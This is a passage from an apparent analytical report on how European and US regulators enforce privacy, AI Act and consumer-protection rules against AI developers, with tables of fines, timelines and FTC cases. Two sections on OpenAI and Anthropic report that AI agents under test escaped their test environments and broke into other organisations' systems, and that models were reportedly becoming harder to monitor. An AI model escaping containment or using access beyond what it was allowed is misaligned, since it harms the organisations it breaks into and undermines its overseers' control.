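The ruling creates a worrying incentive, because a developer can launch in Europe without an establishment, open a Dublin office while a national authority is investigating, and argue that the authority has lost jurisdiction. PPC Land calls this a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. The court's approach has some merit, since a company that faces one lead authority shouldn't also have to defend itself before 26 others. But the new lead authority may have to restart investigations that were nearly complete.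 The ruling comes from one trial court, and courts in other countries may disagree.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) draws a broad conclusion from the annulment in its subtitle, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The subtitle overlooks Replika, which is also a generative AI product and whose fine may well have survived. The paper also reports that the Garante removed the OpenAI decision from its website after the court suspended it. A researcher who collected decisions from official websites in 2026 could therefore have missed both the fine and the reason it disappeared.

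### Announced, upheld and collected

The next table totals the fines in these cases, in millions of euros. It leaves out fines on organisations that merely used AI, such as a Hungarian bank that analysed customers' emotions during phone calls.

| Developer | Announced | Annulled | Not known to be annulled | Known to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview | 95.7 | 0 | 95.7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
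| Luka (Replika) | 5 | 0 | 5 | unknown |
| Total | 115.7 | 15 | 100.7 | 0 |

Courts have annulled 13 percent of the announced fines by value. The other 87 percent appears to stand, but mostly because Clearview did not contest it, and I know of no court that has examined one of these fines and confirmed it. The authorities have collected 4.3 percent of the total if Luka has paid in full, and less, possibly nothing, if it has not.

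These percentages cover only three companies, so they are a poor forecast. A single paid fine of 100 million euros would change them completely.

The collection rate for Irish fines is even lower. The Data Protection Commission (2026) lists fines of 4.038 billion euros up to 20 April 2026. It had collected about 20 million euros by the start of the year, or 0.5 percent of that total, according to TheStory.ie's *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected* (2026). Of the 530 million euros imposed in 2025, it had collected 125,000 euros.

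The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) describes the fines as owed, which is slightly misleading because under Irish law a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection. Most of the €4 billion is still subject to court decisions, and Meta and TikTok may have to pay all of their fines or none. Clearview, by contrast, is ignoring a Dutch fine that is already final. Arthur Cox discusses the High Court's judgment of 3 June 2026 in TikTok's appeal, which came after these figures were published.

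The wait can last years. Ireland fined WhatsApp 225 million euros in 2021, and WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision behind that fine. In February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice was still ruling on whether WhatsApp could bring the challenge. Delay reduces the expected penalty even if the company eventually loses. At an interest rate of 5 percent, and with no interest added to the fine, paying in five years costs a company 78 percent as much as paying today.

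About 4.02 billion euros in Irish fines was uncollected in early 2026, and CMS's total for all countries was 6.11 billion. Even if every other authority had collected all its fines, companies would have paid only about a third of the total. The true share is presumably lower, since companies appeal in other countries too.

The Irish Times reports that companies had paid only 75,000 euros of the fines from 2020, but the authority's list marks at least four fines from that year, worth 265,000 euros, as collected. The discrepancy is negligible in a total of billions, but it would matter a lot to anyone studying small fines on public bodies.

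### Bans and undertakings

An authority can fine a company, ban it from processing data, issue a warning or reprimand, order it to comply with the law or delete data, and suspend data transfers abroad. Adding up fines leaves out the other measures, although a ban can cost an AI developer far more than the fines in the table. The emergency order against ChatGPT took the service offline in Italy for about a month, and OpenAI changed the product to restore access.

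DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, has faced orders but no known GDPR fine. Italy's Garante asked it what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The two companies behind the service answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation.

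An order like this has the same weakness as Clearview's fines, because a company with no European presence can ignore it. To get around this, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025, saying it unlawfully sent users' data to China. Both companies have European offices and a legal duty to assess such reports, but they could decide whether to remove the app.

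The European Data Protection Board has responded to such cases by widening its ChatGPT taskforce to cover all generative AI. The Board describes the taskforce as a forum where authorities exchange information about investigations of companies without a European establishment. It may prevent some duplicated work, but it cannot force companies to pay fines.

An *undertaking* is a promise that a company makes to an authority or a court, often to end a case. The main AI example concerns Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's xAI and offered on the social network X. X's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish data protection authority is the lead authority. In August 2024 it used an urgent power for the first time, going to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend the use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August.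 In September X made the commitment permanent and the authority ended the court case.

This took about a month, compared with more than three years for TikTok's fine. A court undertaking is also hard to ignore, because breaking it can be contempt of court. But X paid no fine, and the court did not rule on whether the training had been lawful. The undertaking covered one set of posts from one summer and did not settle what X could do with later ones.

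The Irish authority returned to that question in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. The European Commission had by then started its own case under the Digital Services Act. Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) notes that the Irish authority's work on AI training has attracted much public interest, while its heavy fines have been for breaching more general duties such as transparency, security and the rules on data transfers. The total on the authority's list of fines hardly changed between January and 20 April 2026, so neither Grok inquiry had led to a large fine by then.

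## The EU AI Act from adoption to first information requests

The cases against Clearview, Luka and OpenAI relied on a privacy law that authorities had been enforcing for years. The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed the much newer AI Act on 13 June 2024. By December 2026, some of its main duties did not yet apply, others had applied to companies for a year or more before the Commission began enforcement, and the only known enforcement actions were requests for information.

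### The calendar

The table gives the gaps rounded to the nearest month. The starting dates come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act. The date enforcement started comes from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

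| Rules | Applicable from | Months since enactment | Enforceable from | Months applicable but not enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 8 | 2 August 2026 | 18 |
| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | 14 | 2 August 2026 | 12 |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 26 | 2 August 2026 | 0 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 5 | 2 December 2026 | 0 |
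| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 42 | 2 December 2027 | 0 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 | 50 | 2 August 2028 | 0 |

The ban on intimate images has the shortest wait because it became law only with the amendment of 8 July 2026. The zeros are based on the assumption that the responsible authorities are ready on the day, which is optimistic for some countries.

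By the Commission's dates, the gap for the eight older prohibitions is 18 months. Some countries could arguably have acted sooner, since the act required member states to set penalties by 2 August 2025. But Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) pointed out that regulators did not clearly have the power to impose them without further national measures, and that many investigative powers would only start a year later. The actual gap was therefore between 6 and 18 months, or longer where a government had still not appointed an authority.

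One of these prohibitions covers untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, which is very close to what Clearview does. But the company has faced no known AI Act case, and a fine under the new rule would be as hard to collect as the GDPR fines.

According to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, developers have until 2027 to bring GPAI models released before August 2025 into line with their duties under the Act. A developer that has published no documentation for such a model has therefore not necessarily broken the law yet.

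Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the year in which it could not punish model developers. The panel now has 60 members, but on 3 August 2026 the Commission was still describing its first meeting as recent, so the panel probably contributed little for most of that year.

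### The postponement

Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* gives the original timetable, under which the duties for high-risk uses would have started in August 2026 and those for high-risk products in August 2027. The amendment delayed the duties for uses by 16 months and those for products by 12 months. It took effect six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would check it. Governments that missed their deadline for setting up these authorities therefore contributed to the delay. It is still defensible, because if the duties had started on time, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, and in many countries nobody could have investigated them. The rules would have applied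 without being enforceable, as the GPAI duties did a year earlier.

At first, the rules will cover fewer systems than even the new dates suggest. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start only has to comply if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the provider has lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model. If a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it can still sell the tool in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Anyone estimating violations in 2028 will need to know when each product was launched to avoid counting many tools that the law does not yet cover.

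### The ladder of powers

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the duties for GPAI models. Lawfare describes powers that escalate in steps:

- Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access that includes source code.
- Under Article 93, it can tell a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
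- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than 9 billion euros. The ceiling is 4 percent under the GDPR and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act.

A procedural regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, details the access the Commission can have when it evaluates a model. This access can extend to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The Commission can also inspect and alter the model's internal state while interacting with it, and can require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' access.

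The Commission can use its other powers without first opening formal proceedings. In an urgent case, it can provisionally keep a model off the market before any proceedings begin, so a tracker that counts only proceedings could miss the most drastic measure available. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings, the company gets at least 21 days to reply.

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is insufficient. It held such dialogues throughout the year before August 2026 and said it would continue and perhaps intensify them once it had those powers.

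If a developer offers commitments during a dialogue to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. But most dialogues leave no public record. A tracker would have shown no AI Act enforcement against model developers from August 2025 to August 2026, although the AI Office was collecting information from them and pressing them to improve their practices.

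Voluntary commitments also affect who gets formal requests. Lawfare notes that under the Commission's guidelines, developers that sign the GPAI code of practice receive more trust, while other developers can expect more requests and have to supply more detail. A developer may therefore receive many requests simply because it did not sign the code.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. The letters were headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The act classes the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale, as models with systemic risk. Their providers received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce such risks.

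Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two groups of requests. One went to some of the developers of the most advanced models and asked:

- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

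Virkkunen said that not every such developer received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

The other group of requests concerned copyright. The Commission sent them to more than 30 developers that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. If a developer ignores the first request, the Commission has to send another, and can fine the developer only if it ignores that one too.

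Later articles give different numbers and dates. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) gives "more than 30" as the total number of recipients, including those asked about safety. It also reports that Virkkunen had now named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) says the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic date from October.

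The two companies' names may only have become public in October, or the Commission may have written to them separately about the summer's incidents. A careful tracker would record the two companies under August with a note about the uncertainty, or leave the date blank. Entering August and October as separate actions would double the count without evidence of a second letter.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the limits of the act

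In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), relying on a Euronews report, says the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the act's scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

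The Commission asked more questions in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal proceeding against either company or fined anyone under the act, and the report that it had issued a fine was false. No national authority is known to have issued a fine under the act either.

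In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. That is accurate in the everyday sense, but coding it as a formal investigation in a dataset would be wrong.

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies will probably argue that the act does not cover the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers made this objection in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

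The act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would be odd if everything before release were exempt. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when the test took place.

The Commission could avoid part of the dispute by focusing on the models the companies sell. If a developer's risk assessment for a released product assumed that its test environments were secure, an escape is evidence that the assessment was poor, whether or not the act regulates the test itself. This case would be narrower and would leave the rules for unreleased models unclear.

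A company could also argue in its defence that the breach carried no penalty at the time. The GPAI duties already applied when the incidents happened, but Article 101, which allows fines, did not apply until 2 August. This defence would not cover a poor risk assessment that the company left in place after that date.

### Who does the enforcing

Because there are so few enforcement actions to count, staff numbers are some of the best evidence of what the AI Office can do. In mid-2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use the new powers has 36 people. The two counts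 may differ because of their dates or because the sources define the unit differently.

Either figure amounts to about one person per company that received a request in August. That may be enough to read the replies, but evaluating a frontier model takes a team. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030, about four times the size of the current unit. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it is not neutral, but nobody seems to be arguing that the unit is too large.

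Under the 2026 amendment, the office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model and those embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect business premises, order companies to keep documents and impose daily penalties. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff, but they put this in the preamble and attached no budget.

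When the AI Office fines a provider of such a system or makes the provider's commitments binding, it has to publish the decision and name the company. If a national authority asks the office to act, the office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. Those refusals would be very useful to researchers, but the amendment does not clearly require the office to publish them.

National authorities enforce most of the rest of the act, including the prohibitions as they apply to other companies' systems. Member states had to name these authorities, and a single point of contact, by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

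By September the situation looked better. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes a database from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research institute, that lists 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Of these, 41 are market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems after they go on sale. Official documents such as laws and decrees support 60 of the entries.

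The March figure counts countries on a Commission list, while the ADAPT Centre counts bodies, and some countries have several. Two-thirds of the 30 countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and telecoms. Eight have one main authority, and Bulgaria and Iceland had not settled on a structure. The ADAPT Centre also found authorities in national law that the Commission's lists did not yet include, so the March count of eight countries was probably too low even then.

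A named authority may still have no investigators. The database records legal roles but not staff, budgets or cases. When enforcement began in August, the Commission said success would depend on member states properly appointing their authorities and giving them enough resources.

### The Digital Services Act as a substitute

While the AI Act was still being phased in, the Commission could already act against some AI products under the Digital Services Act. This law requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In January 2026, the Commission opened a case over Grok's sexualised images to examine whether X had assessed and reduced such risks before adding the chatbot to its platform.

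The AI Act was of little use against Grok at that time because the AI Office had no formal powers until August and the ban on systems that make such images did not apply until December. The older law let the Commission start about ten months before the new ban applied. Counting only AI Act cases would omit this response to one of the year's largest AI scandals.

The Digital Services Act can also cover a chatbot that is not part of a social network. Its strictest duties apply once the Commission designates a service as very large, for which the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in 2025. For ChatGPT, designation means regular risk assessments, independent audits and a maximum fine twice as high as the AI Act's ceiling for model developers. Because designation depends on the number of users, these duties do not cover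 a powerful model that few Europeans use directly.

Under the amended AI Act, if an AI system is part of a very large platform, or is one itself, the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act are the starting point for assessing it. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards. But the Commission can use information it collected under one law for the other only if the company agrees, so officials may have to ask for the same documents twice.

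### Is enforcement too slow?

Critics want the Commission to escalate enforcement faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Lawfare had warned in May that if dialogues produced only vague assurances, developers would conclude that the AI Office did not want a confrontation.

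The Commission can reply that it is following its stated approach. It first contacted companies informally, then made formal requests when some did not answer or sent too little information. It made the first of these requests within a month of its powers taking effect.

The Digital Services Act gives a rough idea of how long a first fine might take. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, within months. The Commission issued its first fine under the act, 120 million euros against X, in December 2025, about 28 months after the duties began. The same interval counted from August 2026 would put the first fine on a model developer around December 2028. Many of the models on sale in August 2026 will have been replaced by then. This is only one precedent, however, and the officials who handled it had more staff and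 years of experience with competition cases.

Slowness is therefore a fairer criticism of the legislators, who allowed 26 months between signing the act and giving the Commission its powers over models, than of the AI Office's conduct since August. There is better evidence that the preceding year of dialogue worked poorly. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, one of the few duties in the act that outsiders can check, and Euractiv reports that many had published only sketchy summaries or none. Some of the missing summaries may be for older models, which have until 2027, but a public form should have been one of the easier things to obtain if dialogue had worked well.

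The open letter's more serious point is that the act's most demanding duties depend largely on what developers declare about their own models, and a request for information mostly produces more declarations. To check them, the AI Office would have to evaluate a model under Article 92, and there is no public sign that it has done so. It still has plenty of time, because the Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach, or until mid-2031 for the summer's incidents. Each step the Commission takes in an investigation interrupts that period.

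## The US Federal Trade Commission's AI cases

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. When the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, seven weeks after the AI Office's first requests, it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception is usually easier to prove, because the FTC can compare what a company promised with what it sold.

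### From a demand to a penalty

The FTC can send a *civil investigative demand*, a kind of subpoena, before it sues anyone. The recipient may not be the company under investigation. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors received demands in an antitrust investigation of Microsoft. A dataset therefore needs separate fields for the company that receives a demand and the company under investigation.

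If the evidence is strong enough, the commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint. Companies often settle at this point by accepting a consent order, which the FTC publishes for 30 days of public comment before it decides whether to make the order final. The FTC can instead sue in federal court when it suspects fraud, and a judge can then halt the business at once and put a receiver in charge.

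The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Once an order is final, however, each breach of it can bring a fine of more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. Even a consent order with no payment therefore matters, because it turns a vague standard into specific duties that the company can be fined for breaching. The FTC can also obtain refunds for customers in some cases, and penalties under narrower laws such as the one on children's online privacy.

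### Twenty-one cases

FTC (2025) lists the agency's AI work from June 2021 to January 2025, and the FTC's AI web page continues the record to July 2026. Both mix AI cases with other material. The web page has 236 items, including press releases and inquiries. FTC (2025) names ten companies that had to substantiate claims about AI, including Drizly and Blackbaud, whose cases were mainly about data breaches.

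The next table includes only cases from these pages in which AI, or data used to build algorithms, was a real part of the dispute. It leaves out Career Step, which allegedly used AI only to sell its training courses. Dates are those of the FTC's first public action, and "assets" means the defendants had to hand over property or money, mostly for refunds.

| Date | Company | Allegation | Kind | Main remedy | Payment |
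|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2021 | Everalbum | Misled users of a photo app about facial recognition | data | delete models | none |
| Mar 2022 | Kurbo (WW) | Collected children's data without parents' consent | data | delete data and algorithms | $1.5 million |
| May 2023 | Edmodo | Collected pupils' data without parents' consent | data | delete models | $6 million, suspended |
| May 2023 | Ring | Used customers' home videos to train algorithms | data | delete data and models | $5.8 million |
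| Aug 2023 | Automators | Promised profits from AI-run online stores | claim | ban from the business | assets |
| Nov 2023 | CRI Genetics | Exaggerated the accuracy of its DNA reports and AI matching | claim | end false claims | $700,000 |
| Dec 2023 | Rite Aid | Facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | system | ban on facial recognition; delete models | none |
| Feb 2024 | Avast | Sold users' browsing data | data | delete data and algorithms | $16.5 million |
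| Jun 2024 | FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from AI-assisted online stores | claim | ban from the business | assets |
| Jul 2024 | NGL Labs | Claimed that AI filtered out bullying | claim | no anonymous messaging apps for under-18s | $5 million |
| Sep 2024 | DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" that could not replace one | claim | evidence for claims; notice to customers | $193,000 |
| Sep 2024 | Ascend Ecom | Promised profits from AI-run online stores | claim | ban from the business | assets |
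| Sep 2024 | Ecommerce Empire Builders | Promised profits from AI-run online stores | claim | ban from the business | assets |
| Sep 2024 | Rytr | Sold a tool that wrote fake reviews | system | ban on review tools, later set aside | none |
| Nov 2024 | Evolv | Exaggerated what its AI weapons scanners could detect | claim | end false claims | none |
| Dec 2024 | IntelliVision | Claimed that its facial recognition was free of bias | claim | end false claims | none |
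| Jan 2025 | accessiBe | Claimed that AI made websites accessible to disabled users | claim | evidence for claims | $1 million |
| Apr 2025 | Workado | Exaggerated the accuracy of its AI-text detector | claim | evidence for claims | none |
| Aug 2025 | Air AI | Promised earnings and refunds to small businesses | claim | ban from selling business opportunities | $50,000 |
| Mar 2026 | OkCupid | Shared users' photos with a facial-recognition firm | data | end false privacy claims | none |
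| May 2026 | Cox Media Group and two others | Claimed that AI targeted adverts from overheard conversations | claim | end false claims | $930,000 |

Thirteen of the 21 cases concern false claims about AI products. Six concern data that companies improperly collected, used or shared, and only two, Rite Aid and Rytr, concern harm from an AI system's output. In January 2025 the FTC also referred a complaint to the Justice Department about the risks of Snapchat's My AI chatbot to young users. That might have become a third case about harm from AI output, but after a referral the department decides whether to sue.

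Four of the five cases in Operation AI Comply, the sweep that the FTC announced in September 2024, were about false claims. Three of those were against sellers of online stores that would supposedly earn money with AI. The FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million to Ascend and $15.9 million to FBA Machine. The promises of easy income would have been just as illegal without AI, so these cases provide little evidence about how the FTC treats companies that develop it.

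DoNotPay is closer to an AI product case. The company said its chatbot would let people "sue for assault without a lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had neither tested the output against a human lawyer's work nor hired any lawyers. The FTC acted against Cox Media Group for falsely claiming to spy on people through a service called "Active Listening". Quartz (2026) reports that the FTC found the service did not listen to anyone and only resold email lists from data brokers.

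The FTC has counted both five and six cases in the sweep. The September 2024 announcement describes Automators as an earlier case, but the January 2025 list includes it in the sweep. The announcement's five cases include FBA Machine, which the FTC had already sued in June. A tracker that added a row for every press release would count that lawsuit twice.

The fixed payments in the table total about $31.7 million, excluding Edmodo's suspended penalty and the handed-over assets. About $23.8 million came from the data cases, and none came from the two cases about AI systems' output. Avast alone paid more than half of the overall total. Headline amounts can far exceed what defendants pay. CFO Dive reports an $18 million judgment against Air AI and its owners, 360 times the $50,000 they will pay because they could not afford the full amount.

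### Deleting models

The January 2025 list describes the orders against Everalbum, Kurbo, Edmodo, Ring and Avast as stopping companies from training AI on "ill-gotten data". The orders also required the companies to delete models or algorithms they had already built. Otherwise, a company could delete the data and keep most of what it had gained from it.

The list starts in June 2021, but the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement that January, in the last days of the first Trump administration. The FTC therefore first used model deletion as a remedy under a Republican chairman. None of the companies sold a large general-purpose model, so these cases are weak evidence that the FTC would order a leading AI developer to destroy its main product.

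The OkCupid case shows that a company may delete a model without a deletion order. In 2014 the dating site gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The settlement bars OkCupid and its parent from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. It includes no payment, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai still certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and it has confirmed deleting the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). A dataset of orders would not record the models' deletion. But the deletion came 12 years after Clarifai received the photos, and the models may not have been worth much by then.

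### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had 43 templates, including one for testimonials and reviews. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

Twenty-four subscribers had each used the tool to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, and another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

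The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people and had acted unfairly by selling a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews. The commissioners voted 3–2 for the case, with two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, opposed. The final order of December 2024 banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. It required no payment but was meant to last 20 years, according to Inside Privacy.

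The majority argued that the tool had almost no legitimate use, because it invented product details that the user had never provided. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the order for similar reasons. MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr* reports its point that users got few fields for facts about the product but various settings for tone and creativity. Ferguson replied that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and anything else someone might use to write a false advertisement.

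Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and "seek to modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation". According to the law firm Reed Smith, the plan also called for a review of investigations begun under President Biden.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. It can do this on its own initiative when it decides that the public interest requires it, and because Rytr agreed, the usual 30-day response period was unnecessary. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself and that its tool was not inherently deceptive. The FTC had also never alleged that Rytr knew of customers misusing the reviews, or even that anyone had published one. Since no injury had been shown, the commissioners concluded that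 the original order protected nobody and only held back innovation.

The complaint lacks evidence that the reviews were published, which is a real weakness, but the case for reversal has weaknesses too. The two commissioners wrote that the complaint acknowledged an honest use, creating "an editable first draft of a review", but the paragraph they cite only describes how quickly the tool generates convincing reviews. They also mention users who generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not the subscriber who generated 83,000. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, and Rytr's records contained the numbers. A court could reasonably have considered whether this gave Rytr reason to know about the fraud, but none did, because Rytr settled first and later agreed to the reversal.

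### Recording a reversal

The order was in force for 371 days, about 5 percent of its intended term. It is better for a dataset to keep every step in the case and record what was in force after each one. Deleting the case would hide that the FTC had brought it, and leaving the 2024 entry unchanged would suggest that the ban still applies.

| Date | Step | Type | Sanction in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
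| 25 September 2024 | Complaint and proposed consent order, 3–2 | enforcement | none |
| 16 December 2024 | Final consent order, 3–2 | sanction | ban on review tools |
| 22 December 2025 | FTC sets the order aside, 2–0 | withdrawal | none |

The withdrawal needs its own code because it is formally an order, so a simple count of FTC orders would treat it as more enforcement in 2025 when it is a sign of non-enforcement. It also differs from the Italian judgment for OpenAI, a court annulment, which is evidence about whether a regulator's decisions survive a challenge. A voluntary withdrawal is evidence about whether the regulator still wants to enforce its own decisions.

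The FTC added one sentence about the reversal to the old description on its AI web page, which still refers to a "proposed order". One copy of the agency's separate case page marks the case "Pending" and does not mention the reversal. Researchers who save such pages should record when they saved them.

Closed investigations are harder to track than withdrawn orders. If the FTC's review led it to drop investigations it had never announced, no tracker would show them.

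### Companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots interact with children and teenagers. The recipients were Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies (Swift and Miller, 2025, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*). Instagram belongs to Meta, so a dataset could count six recipients or seven. According to Mintz (2025), the FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, approve chatbot characters and test for harm.

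The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to provide information for a study even if it does not suspect them of anything. Section 6(b) orders belong in a separate category from civil investigative demands.

The FTC's AI press releases up to July 2026 include no report from the chatbot study and no case resulting from it. The FTC opened a similar study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers in January 2024 and published a staff report a year later. The chatbot study may have had an effect even if its report is late, because the companies had to assemble evidence about their own safety testing. But outsiders would find it hard to trace any resulting changes to the study.

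### OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC had investigated OpenAI before. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in 2023 the agency asked for all the company's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do and how accurate they were, along with documents about the products' risks. No public complaint followed.

The new investigation began in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the same day that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source for the contents of the demands, which were more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent the demands (CBS News, *FTC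 issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC might fit these incidents into consumer law. Some involved unreleased models, which no consumer had bought, so the FTC could have difficulty proving an unfair practice that injured consumers. It might more easily argue that a company overstated its safeguards in its advertising. That would be a deception case, like most of those in the table, and would depend on what the company had said about safety as well as how dangerous its models were.

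The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its share offering to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, writes that this appears to confirm Anthropic's warning of disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence for that is thin, because the FTC's spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received the same kind of demand. The spokesperson gave no details, so OpenAI's executives may have been among them. By early December the FTC had not announced a complaint against Anthropic or OpenAI.

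### Has federal enforcement retreated?

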